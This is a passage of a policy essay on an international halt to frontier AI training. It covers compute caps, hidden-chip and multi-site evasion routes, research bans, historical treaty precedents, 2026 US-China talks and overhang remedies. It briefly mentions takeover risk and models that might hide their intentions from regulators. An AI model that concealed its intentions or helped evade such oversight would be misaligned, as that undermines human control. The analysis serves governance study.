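| 1.9 times | Forethought, compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 7.2 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| 2.2 times | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^23 FLOP | 5.7 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 times | The figure used in MIRI's draft | 4.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
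| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 times | MIRI's estimate for catching up | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The top two rows need caution because Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the rest. MIRI's limit is a million times higher, so methods that need scale could still work under it. The experiments also provide little evidence about post-training or better data, and Epoch AI notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Something close to threefold is a reasonable planning assumption for new capabilities, but a government would be unwise to count on it.

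### Ways around the limit

The table assumes the cheat has only 16 chips. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, having 1,000 hidden H100s instead cuts the wait for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today from 5.8 years to 2.1. With 10,000, the wait is less than four months even if methods never improve. Finding large hidden clusters therefore matters more than choosing exactly the right limit for small ones.

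China's own factories could be a source of hidden chips, because their output doesn't appear in the records of TSMC or Nvidia. If China signed a treaty, inspectors could visit these factories. MIRI's draft covers chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, so its rules would also apply to older factories. According to Barnett and colleagues, existing technology would be enough to spot a new factory. Without China's agreement, other countries could only restrict its supplies and hope that its industry developed slowly.

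Restricting chips may also encourage people to use them more efficiently. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese researchers as incredibly inventive, even though American export controls have left them with far less computing power. A worldwide limit would give every developer the same reason to look for efficient methods.

**Training across many sites.** Someone could evade the limits by connecting many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to discover the connection. The draft therefore also limits a cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so one such site could train a model with up to about 80 billion weights. A larger model would have to be split between sites, which would then exchange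 data constantly over slow connections.

The memory limit restricts model size more than the amount of training. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they lost no time to communication, or in ten weeks if they ran at a tenth of that speed. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $50 million, which is little for a state. Intelligence agencies might notice the purchases or the people involved, but no single site would look unusual.

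Developers can also get more out of a model without further training, by letting it think longer or running more copies. MIRI's draft doesn't count techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, among the methods used to create frontier models. The AI Futures Project expects people to keep making inference more efficient even if all training were paused. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the extra gain came from newer chips, so a halt on chip production would slow it. But if existing models can already do useful AI research, even modest gains would give anyone violating the limits more AI researchers.

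Even perfect chip inspections would not help against a wholly new approach that needed only a few chips, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely such a discovery is.

### Whether to restrict research

MIRI's argument for a research ban is strongest if methods improve steadily regardless of how much compute is available. Forethought replies that if most improvements depend on scale, a firm cap on training compute already prevents much of the progress that a research ban is meant to stop. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this view with evidence that the largest past advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

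The same finding counts against restricting research while compute keeps growing. *AI 2040: Plan A* would increase the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow improvements in methods. Forethought thinks this would be difficult, because larger experiments make good methods easier to recognise. For example, if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of about a hundred at today's scale.

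Forethought is right that a cap makes a research ban less necessary, but the transformer also shows why a cap may not be enough. At 10^17 FLOP, it was about 28 times as efficient as an LSTM. One H100 can do that much computation in less than two minutes, and MIRI's proposed monitoring starts at a level 100,000 times higher. A researcher with the right idea could therefore have tested it without attracting attention. A 28-fold gain would have been hard to ignore, even if small experiments might not have shown how important the transformer would become.

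A research ban would be harder to enforce than to justify. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking the relevant researchers, but think monitoring their work would take significant effort. MIRI's list of approved methods would help inspectors, since an unfamiliar method in a permitted training run would suggest that someone had done banned research. The list would expose a violation only if the new method were used in a run large enough to monitor.

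Inspectors would have to understand a dangerous discovery to recognise it, and their own governments could then use it on hidden chips. Publishing all research, as Plan A proposes, would avoid this but help anyone with hidden chips. A ban would also make it harder for outside experts to judge how dangerous AI had become. There is no good way to share research widely enough to build trust while keeping it from people who would misuse it.

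An imperfect research ban would still help. If it halved the pace, so that methods improved threefold every two years, the compute needed to train a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would fall below the monitoring line in 8.4 years instead of 4.2. If existing models doubled the pace, methods would improve ninefold a year and the same fall would take only 2.1 years, so the ban would have to cover research done by AI as well as by people. Barnett and colleagues think developers could already write a ban on such research into the rules their models follow. But anyone with a model's weights can train it to ignore those rules, so inspectors would still need to see how data centres were using their models.

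If inspectors found almost every cluster larger than 16 H100s, chip limits alone might keep a hidden project from matching a 10^26 FLOP model for about three to eight years. Research limits that halved the pace of progress might extend this to six to thirteen years. If 1,000 H100s remained hidden, the same research limits would help much less, extending the delay from 2.1 years to 2.9 at the threefold rate. Governments would therefore gain more by finding hidden chips first, and would need research limits mainly to make a halt last a decade.

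These are estimates of how long it would take to match a model of roughly today's scale, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. If it needed a hundred times as much compute as that model with today's methods, the threefold rate would add 4.2 years. A single discovery as important as the transformer could cut more than half of that added time, and inspectors might not learn of the discovery until it had produced a model.

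## What past restraint and current diplomacy show

Limits on chips and research are effective only if governments keep to them, and the founders of Mechanize think governments never do so for long when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. History can fairly test that claim, but it can mislead in both directions. People remember the inventions that changed the world and forget those that nobody pursued, so technology seems harder to stop than it is. But a list of abandoned technologies proves little if few people wanted those technologies.

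AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, therefore looks for "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people avoided or slowed despite strong incentives to pursue them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace lists nuclear power, human cloning and gene drives, among others. A less familiar example is a vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. One agency's rule seems to have held back the field for a generation without a treaty.

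### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine have them. Others, such as Germany and Japan, could build them but rely on an American promise of protection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 of plutonium. Producing either requires large plants, so inspectors mainly measure the material at declared sites and compare it with the records. Iraq passed these inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 showed that the government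 had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In Taiwan, a senior nuclear engineer who worked for the CIA exposed the government's weapons programme in 1988.

Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and closed its nuclear weapons programme under American pressure. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Detecting a violation was therefore not enough without a way to make the country stop.

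The treaty did much less to restrain the leading nuclear powers. The world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, before arms agreements and the end of the Cold War brought it down to around 12,000. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Most people still consider the 1968 treaty a success, even though four countries beyond the original five now have the bomb. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a treaty banning it would fail if even one country built it.

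### Biological weapons

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. It gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its military doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned such weapons everywhere but provided no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine producer. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said it employed about 30,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

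Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers. If each employee had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, about 300 people would have reported it annually. Instead it ran for some 15 years, or up to 450,000 person-years, before one defector exposed it. At that rate, a secret AI project of 200 people would have less than a 0.05 percent chance of exposure each year. The Soviet Union was unusually closed, and most of the staff knew only their own part of the work, so the rate per employee should be higher elsewhere, but it could still be far below 1 percent in a police state.

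### Edited children

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. It is much cheaper than building a bomb, and many fertility laboratories could attempt it, but only one researcher, He Jiankui, is known to have produced edited children. He announced the birth of twin girls in China in November 2018, just after a journalist had found his clinical trial in a public register. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

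A survey by Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, published in 2020, found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies from gene-edited embryos and none expressly permitted them. No treaty with inspectors enforced these bans. Doctors need licences, the child is evidence of the offence, and other scientists condemned He Jiankui at once.

People have also had little reason to use heritable editing so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can screen their embryos instead, and a country that wanted to make its citizens more intelligent would wait twenty years for the first results. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study heritable editing, so this restraint may face a stronger test. Of the five cases here, this is the only one in which people stopped before the technology had spread.

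### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when scientists linked them to the loss of the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve CFC consumption. Within five years, governments had tightened it to require a full phase-out, as the evidence improved and companies developed substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the replacements. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Every country eventually joined.

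Factories in eastern China still cheated, making CFC-11 again from around 2012 for use in foam. Atmospheric scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions in 2018 and used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of it to two provinces. An environmental group also found companies that admitted using the chemical. China cracked down, and emissions fell quickly. The cheating took about six years to detect, a delay the ozone layer could withstand.

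### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best example of people giving up something valuable. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. Yet American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978 and then ordered no more for three decades. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident hardened public opposition, but rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already stopped most orders. Economists still argue about how much of the cost came from regulation.

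Austria went further and abandoned a finished reactor at Zwentendorf after voters decided in 1978, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, not to turn it on. So a democracy can stop a technology even after paying for it. But France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors, and China is now building more of them than any other country.

### Where AI fits

| | Value forgone | Who could build it | How cheating came to light | When people stopped it |
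|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High for countries with enemies | Dozens of countries | Samples, informants, and a war | After five countries had them; four more followed |
| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Most countries with a drug industry | A defector | After the great powers had them; one secretly continued |
| Edited children | Low so far | Many fertility laboratories | A public register | Before it spread |
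| CFCs | Moderate, with substitutes available | Chemical companies | Air samples | After worldwide use |
| Nuclear power | High | Dozens of countries | No international ban to break | After it spread, in some countries only |

Like nuclear weapons, AI needs an input that few plants can produce, which makes it easier to restrict. But the amount of uranium in a bomb has changed little in decades, whereas a limit on chips would have to keep falling as training methods improved.

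In other ways AI is closer to biological weapons. The same building and staff can do both legal and forbidden work, and a small secret project releases nothing into the air that other countries could detect. AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of DuPont's replacement chemicals. Specialised AI tools, or chips that can only run finished models, might fill that role, because companies could keep selling them during a halt.

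A weaker version of the Mechanize founders' claim holds. People have given up very valuable technologies, but the leading powers in these five cases never gave up something they expected to be decisive within a year or two. The nearest counterexample is the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting missile defences. It lasted thirty years because each country feared an arms race more than it wanted the defences, and each could use satellites to watch for large radars. A halt to AI would need American and Chinese leaders to reach a similar judgement about superintelligence.

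### From the 2023 letter to the pacing calls

The first prominent attempt to stop the largest training runs failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI that month. No leading company announced a pause. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained at roughly GPT-4's scale or above.

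Governments did become more active in 2023, although the success of ChatGPT might have led them to act even without the letter. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but their declaration set no limits. President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

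Companies made stronger promises than governments did. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a level set in advance. But the companies chose those levels themselves, and nobody could penalise them for changing their minds.

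In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Race models predict this reasoning, and here it came from a company that had made restraint part of its identity. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November shows that it will still slow down voluntarily, but Anthropic chose the length, and six weeks is far from an open-ended pause.

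By September, company leaders were asking for restraint that would bind everyone. Over a single weekend, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower frontier development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Their support matters because companies usually lobby against such rules. But it requires little of them, since none has to slow down until a government makes the restraint law.

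### Public opinion

Americans have favoured slower AI development for years. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of voters preferred slowing it down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. A 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe, or should never exist. Only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development.

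Both sponsors campaign for stricter rules, and a respondent can favour "slowing down" without a particular policy in mind. Gallup's 2025 survey is more persuasive because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In that survey, 80 percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. None of the pollsters asked respondents to accept a specific sacrifice, such as going without a new medicine for several years. And in 2025 hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem.

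The effect on policy has been limited. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Polls showed majority support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies. A year later he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

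Public opinion has so far helped to protect the states' right to regulate AI and to produce disclosure rules, but it hasn't produced a legal limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Opponents of nuclear power had an advantage because they could fight each reactor's permits locally. Data centres need permits too, but a company that loses in one town can build in another, or improve its methods on chips it already has.

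### The United Nations in September

World leaders discussed the issue at the UN General Assembly a week after the chief executives' appeals. Aguirre (2026) summarises the events for the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face breach. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

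Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Since most of the leading companies are American, his refusal outweighs the declaration, at least for now. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but asked each country for practical measures, including licences for developers and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Countries that host no leading developer could still follow his suggestion to exclude from their markets companies that fail basic safety requirements. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked in a similar way, though the United States backed them.

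### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China had held no official AI talks since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. American officials wanted a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, and hoped for at least one round of talks before Xi's visit in September. After delays, they had to fit AI into a meeting on trade.

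China's first public response to the chief executives was cool. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Guo may have been objecting to the warning about a Chinese advantage that Amodei had included with his appeal. In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

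At the September summit, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Both governments published the agreements, and the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the difference, said it respected the American choice and that the parties could seek consensus as the technology advanced. This response leaves room for stronger measures later without committing China to any.

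On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that, a week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

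Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, and that AI should not be autonomous in such decisions. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It says Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by late November neither side had explained how such an agreement would work.

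| Measure | Who stands behind it | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both governments, 2024 | No, only one use |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | No |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's stated expectation | No |
| Human involvement in major military action | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting | No, only one use |
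| Slower frontier development | Company leaders | It would, if governments adopted it |
| Caps on training, chips or research | Neither government | They would |

An incident channel could still be a useful beginning. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water less than seven weeks later. They moved quickly because each could detect such explosions from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, which would have required inspections they could not agree on, and did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. Most limits on AI would be like a ban on underground tests, in that they would require inspections. If the forecasts of automated research in 2027 are right, a wait like the nine years between the hotline and the missile limits would be too long.

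Competition over chips continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions again, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply. Trump and Xi still have tariffs to settle and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

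## What a halt could not undo, and how it might end

If talks like these ever produced a halt, it would stop further progress but not reverse past progress. Models, methods, skilled researchers, chips and paying customers would remain after the last training run. Governments could later undo some of this with difficulty but could never undo the rest, which limits how late a halt can begin and still be useful.

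### What would remain

**Released weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights and others copy them, nobody can recall them. A halt would therefore leave open-weight models available at whatever capability they had already reached. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

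Other measures give a wider gap. In May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.

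If a newly released closed model turns out to be dangerous, these lags give officials roughly three to ten months to react before an open model is likely to match it. They have longer if they learn about the model before its release. Once someone publishes the weights, officials can only try to control the chips that run them, and a large model needs only a couple of dozen chips. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

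**Methods.** Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that "you can't really uninvent algorithms." A company can keep an unpublished method secret for a while, but employees change jobs and spies steal files. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* suggests that developers make leaks less useful by favouring methods that work only at large scale, and by designing their chips and software for each other so that stolen software would run very inefficiently elsewhere. This might defeat a small hidden project, but it would do much less against a state with large data centres.

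**Researchers' knowledge.** Skills fade if nobody practises them. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, in 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, almost everyone who had made it was gone and the records were poor. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars. Knowledge of AI would fade more slowly, because much of it exists as code and newcomers can use existing models to learn it.

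A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted to stop knowledge of advanced methods from spreading. Researchers would need security clearances, and sharing the methods would be a serious crime, as it already is for some military radar technology. One of the plan's authors worried about how this would affect public debate.

**Installed chips** are the easiest item on this list to deal with. Their owners can unplug, seal or destroy them, and they become obsolete anyway. But a government would be asking the owners to give up the money they invested. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that the largest cloud companies would spend about $646 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about 2 percent of American GDP.

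**Economic dependence.** American businesses usually invest around 14 percent of GDP, so $646 billion would be about a seventh of all business investment. That is a rough upper estimate, because some of the money goes abroad or has nothing to do with AI. There is no official figure because the national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Federal Reserve economists point out in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

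AI's share of the recent growth in investment is much larger. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 percent. The economist Dean Baker calls the growth in investment "almost entirely an AI story". *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) adds that spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

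A halt that ended the building boom would still cost the United States less than one might expect from these numbers. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that AI investment and AI-related imports were about equal in the third quarter, so they nearly cancelled out. If American companies stopped buying Taiwanese servers, both would fall, and Taiwan would lose the sales. Some builders could go back to housing, which data centres had squeezed out, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). A fall in share prices is a bigger worry, because stock-market gains account for much of the growth in consumer spending, according to Baker.

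Hospitals and banks that use AI depend on existing models rather than on the building of new ones, so a halt that left existing models running would not disrupt them at first. More hospitals and banks would adopt AI during the halt, making it harder each year to withdraw a model or switch off a data centre.

How much a government can still undo depends on the stage at which it acts.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
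|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public copies exist but aren't very dangerous | Public copies can do some AI research | The developer can still delete the dangerous model | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
| Methods and knowledge | Thousands of people have them | Models have them too, and discover more | The newest may still be one company's secret | Anyone running a copy can draw on them |
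| Chips | Owners can seal them at a financial loss | Sealing them also removes AI researchers | Sealing one company's chips stops the model | Sealing must reach small and hidden clusters |
| Dependence | Mostly on construction and share prices | Increasingly on AI services | Much the same as in stage 2 | Stopping the copies may mean stopping the services |

### How an overhang builds up

A halt on training doesn't by itself stop chip production, so companies keep getting new chips and using them to serve customers. Researchers may also keep thinking of better methods that they aren't allowed to try at full scale. When the halt ends, companies can move many of those chips from serving customers to training within weeks and apply all the new ideas at once. The first new model might then be far more capable than the last one before the halt, with no intermediate models for safety researchers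 to study.

Suppose the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate, and the halt lasts three years. At the end there is

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 16

times as much compute as at the start. If methods have also improved threefold a year, each chip achieves as much as 27 did before, and the combined gain is about 420-fold.

| During the three years | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Total gain |
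|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.5-fold a year, research stops | 15.6 | 1 | 16 |
| Chips grow 2.5-fold a year, methods improve threefold a year | 15.6 | 27 | 422 |
| Companies buy chips only to serve customers, research stops | 7.8 | 1 | 8 |
| No new chips, methods improve threefold a year | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| No new chips, methods improve 1.9-fold a year | 1 | 6.9 | 7 |

The last row uses the slower rate that Forethought calculated for a world in which compute stays fixed.

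The same 422-fold gain would have come without a halt, at 7.5-fold a year. At that pace, a 16-fold gain equals about 16 months of progress, so a world that had stopped research as well as training would still be some 20 months behind where it would otherwise have been. But those 16 months of progress could arrive in a single training run.

It would also make an intelligence explosion faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute speeds one up about fivefold. At that rate, 16 times the compute would speed it up almost sevenfold, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take less than eight weeks. Forethought applies the same estimate to Plan A, which restrains software but lets compute grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks.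 If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt one.

How bad this is depends on what would have happened without a halt. If an intelligence explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the extra chips could create a new danger.

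One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips during a halt. Kokotajlo guesses that they use perhaps half their compute for research and training. If they used that half to serve customers instead, and bought new chips only to keep up with demand, the stock of chips would grow eightfold in three years instead of sixteenfold. Demand might also slow without new models to attract customers. This would help, but an eightfold increase is still large, and a government that can limit production directly has no reason to rely on the market.

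A contributor to Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would in many cases provide 15 to 30 years of delay on their own. That requires methods to improve much more slowly when chips are scarce. If methods kept improving threefold each year, every chip would be about 14 million times as productive after 15 years. At 1.9-fold a year, the gain would still be about 15,000 times.

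### Three remedies and their incentives

**Capping chip production** stops most of the overhang from forming. Tom Davidson of Forethought would start with this cap and let software advance slowly, which is the reverse of Plan A. He argues that this keeps more options open, because a world that needs more chips can build them, although that takes time, while a world with too many would have to destroy very valuable hardware.

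Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable" alternative but has two objections. First, governments can't reverse progress in methods, and he suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to defeat existing safety techniques. Second, plentiful chips would let developers use safer designs that need more compute. For example, a model that reasons in readable English might need ten times the compute of one that reasons in a form only it can interpret.

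Both objections concern a slowdown in which AI keeps improving. In a full halt nobody would be building new kinds of AI, so capping chips would sacrifice little beyond the extra services those chips would have provided. But a cap would make chips more valuable to smugglers and give chipmakers a strong reason to lobby against it, as Nvidia has done with export controls. China would also have to agree to stay at about a ninth of American compute, and would presumably want something in return.

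Plan A proposes **destroying the new chips if the deal fails**. Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could disable them. Kokotajlo's examples are American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need a regular coded message from the rival to keep working. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new chips with little bloodshed, returning both to roughly the compute they had before the deal. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

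They want it to be painful to use. A country that destroys its rival's data centres should expect to lose its own, so it wouldn't do this over a tariff dispute. It would act only if it feared something worse, such as a rival about to build superintelligence.

Forethought points out that the comparison with nuclear deterrence does not hold here. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, a country responding to a violation must strike first, and fear of retaliation gives it a reason to let the violation pass. Suppose an AI takeover would do a country 100 units of harm and losing its own data centres would do 10. It should strike only if that lowers the chance of takeover by more than 10 percentage points. If its economy comes to depend on AI and the harm from losing its data centres rises to 40, it will tolerate almost a 40 percent chance of takeover.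 The threat to strike therefore becomes less believable as the chips it is meant to control accumulate.

Timing makes this worse, because a government that needs several days to detect a violation and several more to decide may act too late if an intelligence explosion takes two weeks. The violator could copy its new model elsewhere before losing its data centres. To stop it from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy its chip factories and eventually its robots. Forethought suggests taking the decision away from people by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres. That would prevent hesitation, but it would require trusting AI with weapons before the halt had established whether AI can be trusted.

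*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, adds that nobody would have a clear signal for when to begin the destruction. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts would disagree about whether a training method was dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also trigger the destruction deliberately, because its rival would lose more. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before then. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that making data centres vulnerable would produce stability, and objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as merely convenient locations.

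Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied to the critique by saying that even this loose arrangement would be significantly better than none. He accepts that governments might hesitate, but argues that they would do so only if they thought things would probably be fine. That is reassuring only if they judge the risk well, and his own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. A cap on production is a safer way to guarantee a halt because it doesn't require anyone to make a ruinous decision within days.

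**Gradual release** would limit how quickly developers could use the overhang when training resumed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which China and the United States raise a ceiling on capability together, at the same rate. A similar ceiling could apply to compute. If governments let training compute double every six months, developers would need two years to use up a 16-fold overhang. But if the stock of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would need almost six years to catch up with it.

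A predictable schedule gives companies a reason to stay in the agreement, since the next increase is never far away. It also makes cheating most attractive at the beginning, when the largest number of existing chips is off limits. Gradual release works much better alongside a production cap than in place of one.

### A halt that never ends

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought this could happen without anyone intending it. A government could extend a temporary pause, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and in 2023 it closed its last reactor.

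Barnett gave two reasons to expect extensions. Regulators may demand proof that a new model is safe, which nobody can supply if the model might be hiding its intentions. The overhang and the fear of lifting the halt also grow with every year it lasts. He thought that keeping the halt going for decades as training became cheaper might require a global police state, which would be a bad outcome even for people who wanted the halt.

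Kokotajlo's second reason is another argument for capping chips, because a halt with no overhang is less frightening to end. His first is harder to answer. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but doubts that human researchers could solve it by themselves in ten years. Plan A would give the problem to a vast number of AIs that are as good at research as the best humans. A full halt would prevent anyone from building those AIs, leaving people and today's models to do the work. So the more completely a halt stops capability progress, the longer it may take to meet any condition for ending it that depends on solving alignment.

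### A halt that collapses

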